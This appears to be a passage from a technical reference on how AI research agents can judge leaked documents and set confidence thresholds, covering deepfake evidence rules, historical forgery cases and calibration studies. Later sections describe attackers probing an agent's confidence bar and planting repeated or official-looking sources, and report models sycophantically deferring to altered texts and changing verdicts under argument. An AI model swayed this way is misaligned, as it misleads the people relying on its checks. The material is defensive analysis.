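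Each signature covers only one email, so an agent that verifies nine emails in a leak can't assume that the tenth is genuine, especially if the tenth is the one getting news coverage. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described how hackers had stolen documents from the journalist David Satter and altered some before publishing them. One change made articles critical of the Russian government look foreign-funded.

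### Whether what it says is true

An authentic document can still be wrong, because its author may have been mistaken or dishonest. A treasury clerk's record of a payment, made on the day the money left the account, is stronger evidence than a diplomat's note of a rumour about it. The agent should ask how the author knew, as it would with an unnamed official in a news story.

The agent should also look for details that would have been hard to guess. If a leaked memo gives the minister's correct job title and the date of a public speech, almost any forger would have got these right too, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If it gives the exact amount of a payment that the treasury discloses only six months later, the ratio may be very high. But such a detail is strong evidence only that someone with inside knowledge wrote the memo, and an insider can mix true details with false ones.

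### What American courts ask for

American federal courts apply different standards to different questions about evidence. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes the current rules and two draft rules on AI.

| Rule | What somebody has to show | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | The item is what the party offering it says it is | Enough evidence for a jury to find so |
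| 104(a) | Most other facts that decide whether a court can admit evidence | More likely than not |
| 702 | An expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods | More likely than not |
| Draft 901(c), first step | Generative AI fabricated the item | Enough evidence for a jury to find so |
| Draft 901(c), second step | The item is authentic | More likely than not |
| Draft 707 | AI output offered without an expert is reliable | More likely than not |

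Rule 901(a) is easy to satisfy. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), the defendant claimed a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. The standard can be this low because the judge decides only whether the jury may consider the item, and the jury can still conclude that it is a forgery.

Expert evidence must meet a higher standard. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that facts under Rule 104(a) must be shown to be more likely than not true, but that standard isn't in the rule's text. Many courts left weaknesses in an expert's methods for the jury to weigh, when the judge should first have decided whether the methods were reliable enough. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 therefore added the standard to that rule's text. In May 2026 the committee voted to propose the same change to Rule 104(a).

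Rule 901(a) is a good model for deciding whether to mention a document, but not for deciding whether to call it genuine. If an agent reads that a court "admitted" the minister's email, it shouldn't write that the court found the email authentic, because the judge may have decided only that a reasonable jury could find it authentic.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The draft covers claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item. The challenger has to give notice before trial and present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is a fake. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, or the judge will exclude it. Otherwise, the ordinary low standard applies.

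The first step is meant to block empty objections. Without it, a party could call every video a deepfake and force the other side to pay for experts. The second step exists because anyone can now make a convincing fake cheaply. A witness who recognises a voice would normally satisfy Rule 901(a), but the draft's explanatory note says this will not ordinarily be enough once the challenger has shown grounds for suspicion, since a good fake can fool someone who knows the voice.

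*DeMissie v. Ford* (2026) shows roughly how such a dispute might go. A man suing a Las Vegas casino said someone had inserted speech into the footage of his encounter with its security staff, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police and the casino's owner submitted statements, one of them from a forensic analyst, that the footage was in its original form. The man offered nothing in reply. The judge watched the footage, saw no sign of alteration and rejected the claim.

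New York's highest court took a different approach in *Matter of M.S.* (2026). By four votes to three, it excluded videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority noted that someone with technical skills had had custody of the videos. It gave no weight to the fact that the furniture in them matched the room's, because fabricators often start from real images. That is a good point, but the dissenting judge Madeline Singas objected that nobody had offered evidence of fabrication, and cited the federal draft as a better approach. If suspicion based on someone's skills is enough, almost any recording made by someone good with computers could be excluded.

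In September 2026 Capra proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, which Brinsa summarises:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- a copy in place of the original file
- gaps in custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound or its timing
- known use of generative AI by the party offering the item
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

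An agent shouldn't use this as a checklist for leaks, because most genuine leaks would fail it. They often arrive as copies, without metadata or a custody record. The agent should estimate how much more common each defect is among forgeries than among genuine leaks from the same kind of source. If 80% of genuine leaks and 90% of forged ones lack metadata, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 and hardly matters. If reliable records contradict 2% of genuine leaks and 40% of forged ones, a contradiction has a ratio of 0.05, and the agent should probably reject the document.

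The draft also assumes that judges can decide whether an item is authentic. In *Mendones* the judge was suspicious of other exhibits too, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to test them. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes the three law scholars' argument that the existing rules tacitly assume people can tell real media from synthetic media well enough. If people can't, a higher threshold will mainly help whoever has the better custody records.

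### The liar's dividend

As fakes become common, people can more easily dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake, a benefit lawyers call the liar's dividend. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes the Council's guidance on such claims. Under this guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it, but should decide from the rest of the evidence.

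An agent can use the same approach if the minister says the email is an AI fake. A minister who wrote it would probably deny it 95% of the time, and one who didn't would deny it 99% of the time. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, so it should barely change the agent's estimate. A copy of the original message with a different date should change the estimate more.

The spread of deepfakes should still affect the prior odds. If AI raises the share of forgeries among leaks of this kind from 5% to 20%, the prior probability that the email is genuine falls from 95% to 80%. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 could previously have accepted the email on its source's record alone, but would now need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25. The agent should make this adjustment once for all documents of that kind, whether or not anyone calls a particular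 one fake.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng makes a similar argument against the draft rule. If deepfakes become common, he says, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on whoever presents them, as they have with other technologies. Capra replies that fakes would fool many jurors before they adjusted, and that a general distrust of video would apply equally to real and fake ones. The second objection is weak against an agent that updates properly, because the agent only starts from the base rate and can still use evidence about the particular video to distinguish real from fake.

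Broad doubt can also mislead a jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration that text messages are easy to fake, because the defendant hadn't connected it to the messages in the case. The committee would rely on existing rules like the one applied there to control such arguments, but these rules don't always keep them from the jury. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court rejected a deepfake claim that had no evidence behind it, but the defendant had already argued it to the jury.

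### Why neither draft is law

The committee decided in May 2026 not to put Rule 901(c) out for public comment. Furman says the main reason is that few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. The committee wants wording that it can propose quickly if that changes.

It also relied on a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. According to Brinsa, 931 judges responded, or 45% of those asked. Fifteen said a party had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake, most of them only once. A majority still favoured a rule.

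Fifteen judges is 1.6% of respondents, but that figure isn't an estimate of the share of exhibits that are fake. The survey counted challenges, including any baseless ones, and missed every fake that nobody noticed. One judge told the researchers about a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material had helped get a person indicted. The case was dismissed, its docket contains no ruling on authenticity, and nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

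Waiting has a downside because the process is slow. Capra calculated that even if the committee had approved the draft for comment in May, it could not have taken effect before December 2028.

Draft Rule 707 deals with openly acknowledged AI output, such as a program's judgment that two artworks are similar. Output offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702, and the revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. The rule would probably cover a research agent's conclusion that a letter is forged. The Department of Justice opposed the original draft, arguing that courts already handle machine output well and that the rule would make trials more expensive. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026), and the committee put off action on it too. Bloomberg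 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

On October 15, 2026, the committee heard from a panel that included OpenAI, Meta and academic experts on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Neither draft is in force, so the low standard of Rule 901(a) still applies to alleged deepfakes in federal courts.

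### The Killian memos

On September 8, 2004, eight weeks before the US presidential election, CBS News broadcast a report based on memos that Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian had supposedly written in 1972 and 1973. According to the memos, George W. Bush had failed to obey an order to take a medical examination while serving in the Texas Air National Guard. Killian had died in 1984, and CBS had only photocopies of the memos.

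One document examiner had vouched for a signature, but not for the memos. A genuine signature on a photocopy shows little about the text above it, because anyone can copy a signature from another page. CBS was also reassured when the White House didn't dispute the memos, but that silence provided almost no evidence that they were authentic, because the White House had received its copies from CBS.

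Bloggers soon pointed out that the memos looked as if they had been typed on a modern word processor. Bill Burkett, who had supplied them, then admitted lying about where he got them. He gave a new source, whom CBS couldn't find, and said he had burned the originals. On September 20 CBS said it could not prove that the memos were authentic and should not have used them.

An agent asked on the night of the broadcast could have said that CBS had copies of memos bearing Killian's name, hadn't shown where they came from, and had an expert opinion only on a signature. It should have left the authorship unresolved. By January 2005, the typography expert for an independent panel commissioned by CBS had concluded that the memos were produced on a computer. Since there were also no originals and no credible source, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 could then reasonably have called Killian's authorship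 refuted, while noting that the panel itself had not ruled on authenticity.

That verdict wouldn't have settled whether Bush had obeyed the order. Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, said she hadn't typed the memos and thought they were fake, but she also said they reflected what Killian believed. The agent would have had to look for other records of Bush's service.

### The Steele dossier

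On January 10, 2017, BuzzFeed News published 35 pages of reports about Donald Trump and Russia, warning readers that the allegations were unverified and that the document contained errors. Nobody seriously disputed that the reports were authentic, in the sense that Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, had written them for a client. The public learned later that year that Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic Party had paid for the research.

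An agent could have said in January 2017 that a former intelligence officer had compiled the reports in the Steele dossier from unnamed sources, and that nobody had publicly confirmed their main allegations. It should have labelled each of those allegations "not enough evidence". Steele's career made it more likely that he had accurately reported what his sources told him, but it was much weaker evidence that the sources were right.

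The Justice Department's inspector general examined Steele's reports in 2019. The FBI had been able to corroborate only limited information in them, much of it already public, such as dates and job titles. Steele's main source had told the FBI that some of the material was hearsay and that Steele had made it sound firmer than it was. Investigators also concluded that at least one claim, that Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen had gone to Prague, was false. An agent could then have changed that claim's status to "refuted" and left others open.

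The case also included circular reporting. When the FBI applied for permission to wiretap a former Trump adviser, Carter Page, it cited Steele's reports and a Yahoo News article for which Steele was a source. An agent that counted both as separate evidence would have used his information twice.

### The Hunter Biden laptop

On October 14, 2020, the *New York Post* published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. A repair shop owner in Delaware said Hunter Biden had left it at his shop in 2019 and never collected it. The FBI took the laptop that December, but the owner had kept a copy of the drive, which reached the *Post* through Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer.

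Caution was reasonable because the material had come through a political opponent three weeks before an election. Fifty-one former intelligence officials wrote that the story resembled a Russian operation, but also that they didn't know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement. Many people remembered only the first part. Twitter blocked links to the story, then reversed its decision two days later.

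At that point an agent should have said that the emails were unverified, that the *Post* had described how it got them, that nobody had shown them to be forged, and that a test was available. The *Post* had published an image of its most important email, in which an adviser to a Ukrainian energy company thanked Hunter Biden for the chance to meet his father. An image has no signature to check, but later that month a news site gave the complete email file to Robert Graham, a security researcher, who found its DKIM signature valid.

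The agent could then have called that email authentic, in the sense that Google's mail system had signed it. The signature didn't prove that the meeting had taken place or that the other emails on the drive were authentic.

In March 2022 *The Washington Post* reported on two experts' tests of a copy of the laptop's drive, which held nearly 129,000 emails. One expert verified 1,828 of them from their signatures, and the other verified nearly 22,000, or about 17%. Neither found clear evidence of tampering, but other people had added folders to the drive, and poor handling had destroyed some of the evidence that could have settled the matter. Rather than call the whole laptop genuine or fake, an agent could support the authenticity of each verified email and leave the rest unresolved, while treating them as more likely to be genuine than it would have in 2020.

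### The letter to Larry Nassar

In December 2025 the Justice Department released thousands of pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They included a handwritten letter, signed "J. Epstein", to Larry Nassar, the former gymnastics doctor imprisoned for sexual abuse. The letter made an accusation about the president. The department first said it was checking whether the letter was real, and later that day said the FBI had confirmed it was fake.

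The department gave three reasons. The handwriting didn't appear to match Epstein's, the return address lacked the name of his jail and his inmate number, and the postmark was from northern Virginia and dated three days after he died in a New York jail.

The letter came from the government's own files, which made its custody record look good but showed only that investigators had held it. The Associated Press had also reported in 2023 that staff had found a returned letter from Epstein to Nassar in the jail's mail room. That report probably concerned the same letter, and finding a letter doesn't show who wrote it, though an agent might have treated the report as independent confirmation.

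Before the department's second statement, an agent could have said that the release included a letter bearing Epstein's name, that the postmark gave strong reason to doubt its authenticity, and that the department was checking. The agent shouldn't have attributed the accusation to Epstein.

Afterwards the agent had to consider that the department answered to the president whom the letter accused. An official denial from an interested party is weak evidence on its own, but anyone could check the postmark against the date and place of Epstein's death. Suppose 1 in 200 genuine letters would have such a postmark, and 1 in 4 forged ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.005 ÷ 0.25, or 0.02. An agent that was initially 80% sure the letter was genuine would end up about 7% sure, and with a threshold of 0.9 it could call Epstein's authorship refuted. These figures are invented, but the postmark would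 have to be far less informative to change the verdict.

### What would settle how much to trust a document

Nobody knows how often leaked documents are forged, and the available figures mostly measure something else. For example, the British loss adjuster McLarens reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in insurance claims in early 2023. An agent can't turn that rise into a base rate without knowing how many suspected fakes there were before, and some of them may be genuine.

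Researchers could build a register of leaked documents and enter each one on the day it appears, before the outcome is known. They would record what kind of source it came from: a government release, a whistleblower known to a newspaper, an anonymous upload or a hacking group. They would also record which checks were possible and what each one found. Several years later, they would mark each document as genuine, altered, forged or still unsettled, and separately count how often its main claims proved true.

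Documents that can't be settled either way make the share of bad ones uncertain. Suppose that of 100 anonymous uploads, 55 prove genuine, 10 prove altered or forged, and 35 stay unsettled. The share that is altered or forged is then between 10% and 45%. An agent that dropped the unsettled documents would calculate 10 ÷ 65, or 15%, which is right only if they are altered or forged at the same rate as the settled ones. Skilled forgeries are harder to expose, so the true figure could well be higher.

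The register would need a fairly large number of documents from each reliable source. If a source's first 20 documents all prove genuine, its forgery rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 60 genuine documents in a row to show that the rate is below 5%. Few whistleblowers publish that many, so researchers would have to group similar sources.

A second experiment could measure how much a good metadata match or a plausible custody story proves when the forger is careful, which the register alone couldn't show. Researchers would give agents a mix of genuine files and forgeries made by people who know which checks the agents use. Some emails would be complete files and others screenshots.

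## Whether an agent's confidence can be held to a numerical bar

The worked examples so far compared thresholds with probabilities whose assumptions were explicit, but a working agent's confidence figure is just generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model may have learned how people express confidence without learning how often they are right. Developers therefore have to check the figures against claims they already know to be true or false.

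### Measuring calibration

The usual check is to group an agent's verdicts by stated confidence and calculate the share of each group that is correct. A reliability diagram plots this share on the vertical axis against stated confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it.

Suppose an agent gives 200 verdicts on claims with known answers.

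| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.7 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50% | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, give the formula as

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

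where *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in group *b* and *N* is the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.105.

With a bar of 0.8, the agent commits only to the 100 verdicts in the first row, and one in four of them is wrong. Someone who took the 0.9 confidence at face value would expect one in ten to be wrong. The ECE of 0.105 understates this gap because it includes verdicts below the bar. A developer who publishes a bar should also publish the share of verdicts above it that are correct.

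For a bar to work, the agent must also be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The standard measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent that called every AVeriTeC claim refuted with 62% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but any bar would let through either all of its verdicts or none.

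### How the 2026 models do

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six companies' flagship models 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. The table shows the answers two of the models gave with confidence of 90 or more out of 100.

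| Model | Documents | Answers at 90 or more | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 123 of 123 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 118 of 123 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full folder | 81 of 118 | 88.9% |

When Fable 5 is given only the relevant documents, raising the confidence bar from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts its wrong answers from 12 to 5 but also removes 13 right ones. The same change has no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, because its confidence is above 0.9 on every answer.

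In the full folder, running out of search budget was a more useful warning sign of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors than the model's confidence figure. The model used up its budget in a fifth of the trials and had to answer with what it had found. It was right in 44% of those trials and 88% of the others. An agent that abstained whenever its budget ran out would have made 12 errors in 98 answers, compared with 22 in 118 for one that used a confidence bar of 0.9. Nobody planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but developers could easily log such signs.

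The true gap for GPT-5.6 Sol is probably smaller than the table shows. An audit found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, for example because a date was in a different format. Across all six models, a provisional rescoring lowered the share of wrong answers given with a confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%. The models' errors were positively correlated under both scorings, so agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than it looks.

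The same model can be well calibrated on another task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Most of the models tested a month earlier were overconfident, one by 29 points.

Other tests have also had mixed results. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, two models beat the human tester on a score that penalises misplaced confidence, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state its odds for each. On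 the 87 conjectures left after an audit, the odds had an AUROC of 0.714, which means they predicted which problems the model would solve somewhat better than chance. Newer flagship models have come out since these tests, and a developer would have to measure the calibration of each one.

### Moving the bar, and why it doesn't stay put

An overconfident agent can still be useful if its overconfidence is consistent enough to correct. One common correction, called temperature scaling, divides the log odds of each stated probability by a constant. For the agent in the first table, the right constant is 2, and dividing the log odds by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A stated 0.7 becomes about 60%.

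The developer can then work backwards from a target accuracy to the confidence the agent must state. To be right 80% of the time, the agent needs corrected odds of 4, so it must state odds of 16, which is a confidence of 0.94. For 90% accuracy, it must state a confidence of 0.988. None of its 200 verdicts reaches either level, so it would have to search further or abstain.

The developer has to choose the constant on one set of claims and test it on another, or the result will partly reflect chance. A small test set leaves a wide margin of error. If 45 of 50 verdicts above the new bar are right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

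Conformal methods return a set of possible verdicts that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and the agent publishes a verdict only when the set contains exactly one. But the 90% is an average over all claims. If the agent publishes verdicts on only 40% of claims and all the errors are among them, a quarter of its published verdicts will be wrong.

Both corrections assume that new claims resemble the old ones. Suppose an agent marks 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones "supported, 0.95". If half the held-out claims are true, those verdicts are right 60 ÷ 65 = 92% of the time. If the developer then uses the agent on anonymous leaks, of which only a fifth are true, the same verdicts are right 12 ÷ 16 = 75% of the time, even though the agent still marks the same percentages of true and false claims "supported".

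A developer who knows the new share of true claims can adjust the agent's confidence to account for the change. Adjusting it is harder if the agent also becomes worse at telling true claims from false ones, which may well happen when it moves from checking published statistics to checking forged letters.

### Hedges about its own answers

Research agents often write "probably" instead of a number. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether a model's hedges mean the same thing from one task to the next, even if people would use the words differently. Liu and Cohan had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets and hedge when unsure. To estimate how confident a model really was in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged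 these estimates across all the model's sentences with "probably" in a dataset to get its value for the word on that dataset.

Within one dataset, these values predicted GPT-5's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one dataset to another, the error rose to 0.26. So a developer who finds that an agent's "likely" means 80% for one kind of claim can't assume it means 80% for another.

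Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. Their ranking by confidence was also inconsistent between datasets. Other models ranked their hedges more consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Excluding the unhedged sentences lowered the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 0.88 to 0.27.

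The experiment measured whether a model's answers were consistent across samples, not whether they were correct. A model that repeats the same mistake in every sample counts as fully confident. Rewriting can also remove hedges from an agent's report, so even a well-chosen "probably" may not reach the reader.

### Confidence that follows the last argument

An agent's confidence should depend on the evidence, but it may depend on how well somebody argues. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. The experiment assigned sides at random, so if argument couldn't sway a judge, each advocate should have won half the time before that judge.

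Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to 91% of the time.

Swapping the order of the two sides changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes are random. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs on the same case might disagree up to 15% of the time. Randomness alone may therefore explain its 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs might disagree about 6% of the time, but swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts.

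The smallest models were sometimes the hardest to sway when they saw both sides, apparently because they couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. They changed their first decision most of the time when they saw only an argument against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw the opposing argument alone, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its own earlier answer. GPT-5.1 changed its decision more often when it saw the argument alone (17%) than when the argument came as a user's reply (11%).

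These were hard cases without an agreed answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, and a good judge has to be open to persuasion. The order effect is harder to excuse. A fact-checking agent could judge each claim twice, reversing the order of the evidence the second time, and abstain if the verdict changes.

### Deference to official-looking text

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the real legal texts, then with texts altered to point towards a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to ignore text that seemed misleading. The medical columns show results from the same test on exam questions for doctors.

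| Model | Law, memory | Law, real text | Law, altered text | Medicine, memory | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 18.8% |

With altered law texts, the two stronger models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. They often abandoned answers they could have given correctly from memory. Even at the lowest level of alteration, where a fifth of the context was false, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7%, compared with 88.4% with the real texts.

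Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more inclined to rationalise false authority. Larger models may instead be better at following documents, which a fact-checking agent should normally do, because its memory is a poor guide to whether a law is still in force. Either way, the agent needs to check a text's source before reading it, for instance by fetching the law from the official site. The study tested no 2026 flagship models, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

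### What curated evidence changed

The largest published test of chatbots on political claims, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used 15 models that are now old, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It compared them on 6,137 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The study scored the models by macro F1, which gives each of the six labels equal weight.

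Standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone, and reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version. Gemini's search versions did worse than the same models without search and almost never cited a page.

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a searchable collection. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, and the best set-up improved from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its label.

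This is encouraging for checking old rumours, which an agent can look up, but it shows little about whether a model can weigh evidence on a claim that nobody has checked, like the one about the minister. The models could also answer "not enough information", but the main scores excluded that label because PolitiFact has no equivalent.

### Failures in use

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on unchecked claims. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their article on it, and again afterwards. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. Several models accepted as real a fake photo of a broken window on a Ryanair flight, and Grok said a fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv.

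Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors don't yield an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel and said its website debunked the same claims consistently. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to posts instead of the images themselves.

Other tests in 2026 gave different results on how serious the problem is. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic topics. The most common weaknesses included presenting old information as current. A minimum confidence score wouldn't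 catch that kind of error if the model assigns high confidence to an outdated figure.

### Denying things that happened

Chatbots also reject true claims. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, after Full Fact published its article, but then claimed that Mamdani wasn't the mayor. It had earlier made a similar mistake about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and corrected it only after several prompts, rdnewsnow reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published a correction. In March 2026 Grok labelled a real photo of a large fire in Glasgow as AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

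The two errors about politicians probably arose because the model's training data predated their taking office, though nobody has confirmed this. If a model's training data implies a 1 in 1,000 chance that a candidate is mayor, a news report with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises that only to 9%. An agent that denies claims with a probability below 20% would then wrongly deny that the candidate is mayor. A second independent report of the same strength would raise the probability to 91%.

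An agent that searches only when its confidence is low, as EAVer does, might never see either report. For anything that can change, such as who holds an office, it should search first and treat its memory as possibly out of date.

An agent that has seen many fakes may start with a low prior that a picture of a dramatic fire is real, but a statement from the fire brigade or pictures from a second photographer should easily outweigh that prior.

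At least four of the 39 chatbot errors in Full Fact's test were denials of something real. But Full Fact mostly chooses claims that look false, so the test gives chatbots few chances to make this mistake, and a chatbot that called every viral picture a fake would do well.

### When somebody aims at the bar

Anyone who can use a public agent can find out roughly where its bar is by publishing a story, asking the agent about it, and adding or rewriting material until the verdict changes. Keeping the bar secret slows this down only a little.

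Suppose an agent gives a false accusation a starting probability of 1% and doubles the odds for each new article that repeats it. After ten articles the odds are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%, and the accusation passes a bar of 90%. If the agent counted the ten articles as one source, the probability would rise only to 2%.

Ten articles is very few compared with the roughly 17,000 that the Pravda network published, on average, for each false claim it spread in 2024. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the network published 3.6 million articles that year to spread 207 false claims. NewsGuard says these claims reached AI models through repetition.

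Current chatbots handle known propaganda campaigns fairly well. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. However, a falsehood is easier to debunk when reporters have already written about it, and there may be no coverage of a new forgery aimed at one minister.

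The experiments on argument and authority suggest that one polished, official-looking document could sway some agents more than a hundred blogs. Planted evidence also undermines a confidence threshold that was reset using old claims, because the new false claims come with better evidence than the old ones did. The best defence is to give weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a record on the treasury's own website or a valid email signature, and to give no weight to repetition.

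### Consequences for the three views

The strict view relies least on stated confidence, because a program can check whether a quotation exists and whether it comes from an approved source. But the system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied also applied a 0.6 bar to the judge's own confidence figure, and its rules overturned many correct verdicts. The deference results are a more serious worry, because an agent that accepts whatever a cited passage establishes can be misled by a single convincing forgery.

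The cost-based view depends most on the model's stated confidence. A developer can calculate that accusations need a bar of 0.9, but that bar excludes few answers if the model gives nearly all of them a confidence above 0.9. The approach looks workable for models whose confidence varies widely, on kinds of claim with many settled examples. Leaked letters have few such examples, so a developer has no good way to set the bar for them and should require specific evidence instead.

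An agent that reports its confidence and lets readers judge each claim avoids applying a hidden bar, but it still gives them the same doubtful number. It can partly make up for this by linking each statement to a passage that readers can open, which Sánchez calls a receipt. Readers who rely on the word "probably" will be misled if the agent uses it for different levels of confidence on different pages.

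A fair test would use settled claims to reset one agent's bar, aiming for 90% of the verdicts above it to be right. It would then test that bar on four new sets: claims of the same kind, claims from six months later, claims of a different kind, and claims for which a hired team has planted sources, knowing where the bar is. Each set should include claims about real events that sound unlikely and happened after the model was trained. With 400 verdicts above the bar in each set, the measured accuracy would be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure.

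If accuracy stayed near 90% on all four, that would supply the number the cost-based view requires. If it fell only on the different kind of claim, developers would need a separate bar for each kind. If it fell mainly on the planted set, strict rules about where evidence comes from should take priority over any bar. Readers could also judge the same claims with and without the agent's figure. If they did better without it, the agent should leave it out.

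## A graded standard for agents, worked through, and where it breaks

With so few settled examples of leaked letters, a standard for them needs to specify the evidence required as well as the probability. The following standard is this reference's own proposal. It borrows from courts, forensic laboratories and military intelligence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. An agent would:

1. split the claim into parts, and keep the original claim as well;
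2. grade the source and the content separately;
3. trace each report to its origin, and count each origin once;
4. set the bar by the cost of error, before weighing the evidence;
5. state the verdict in words no stronger than the evidence;
6. name what would change the verdict.

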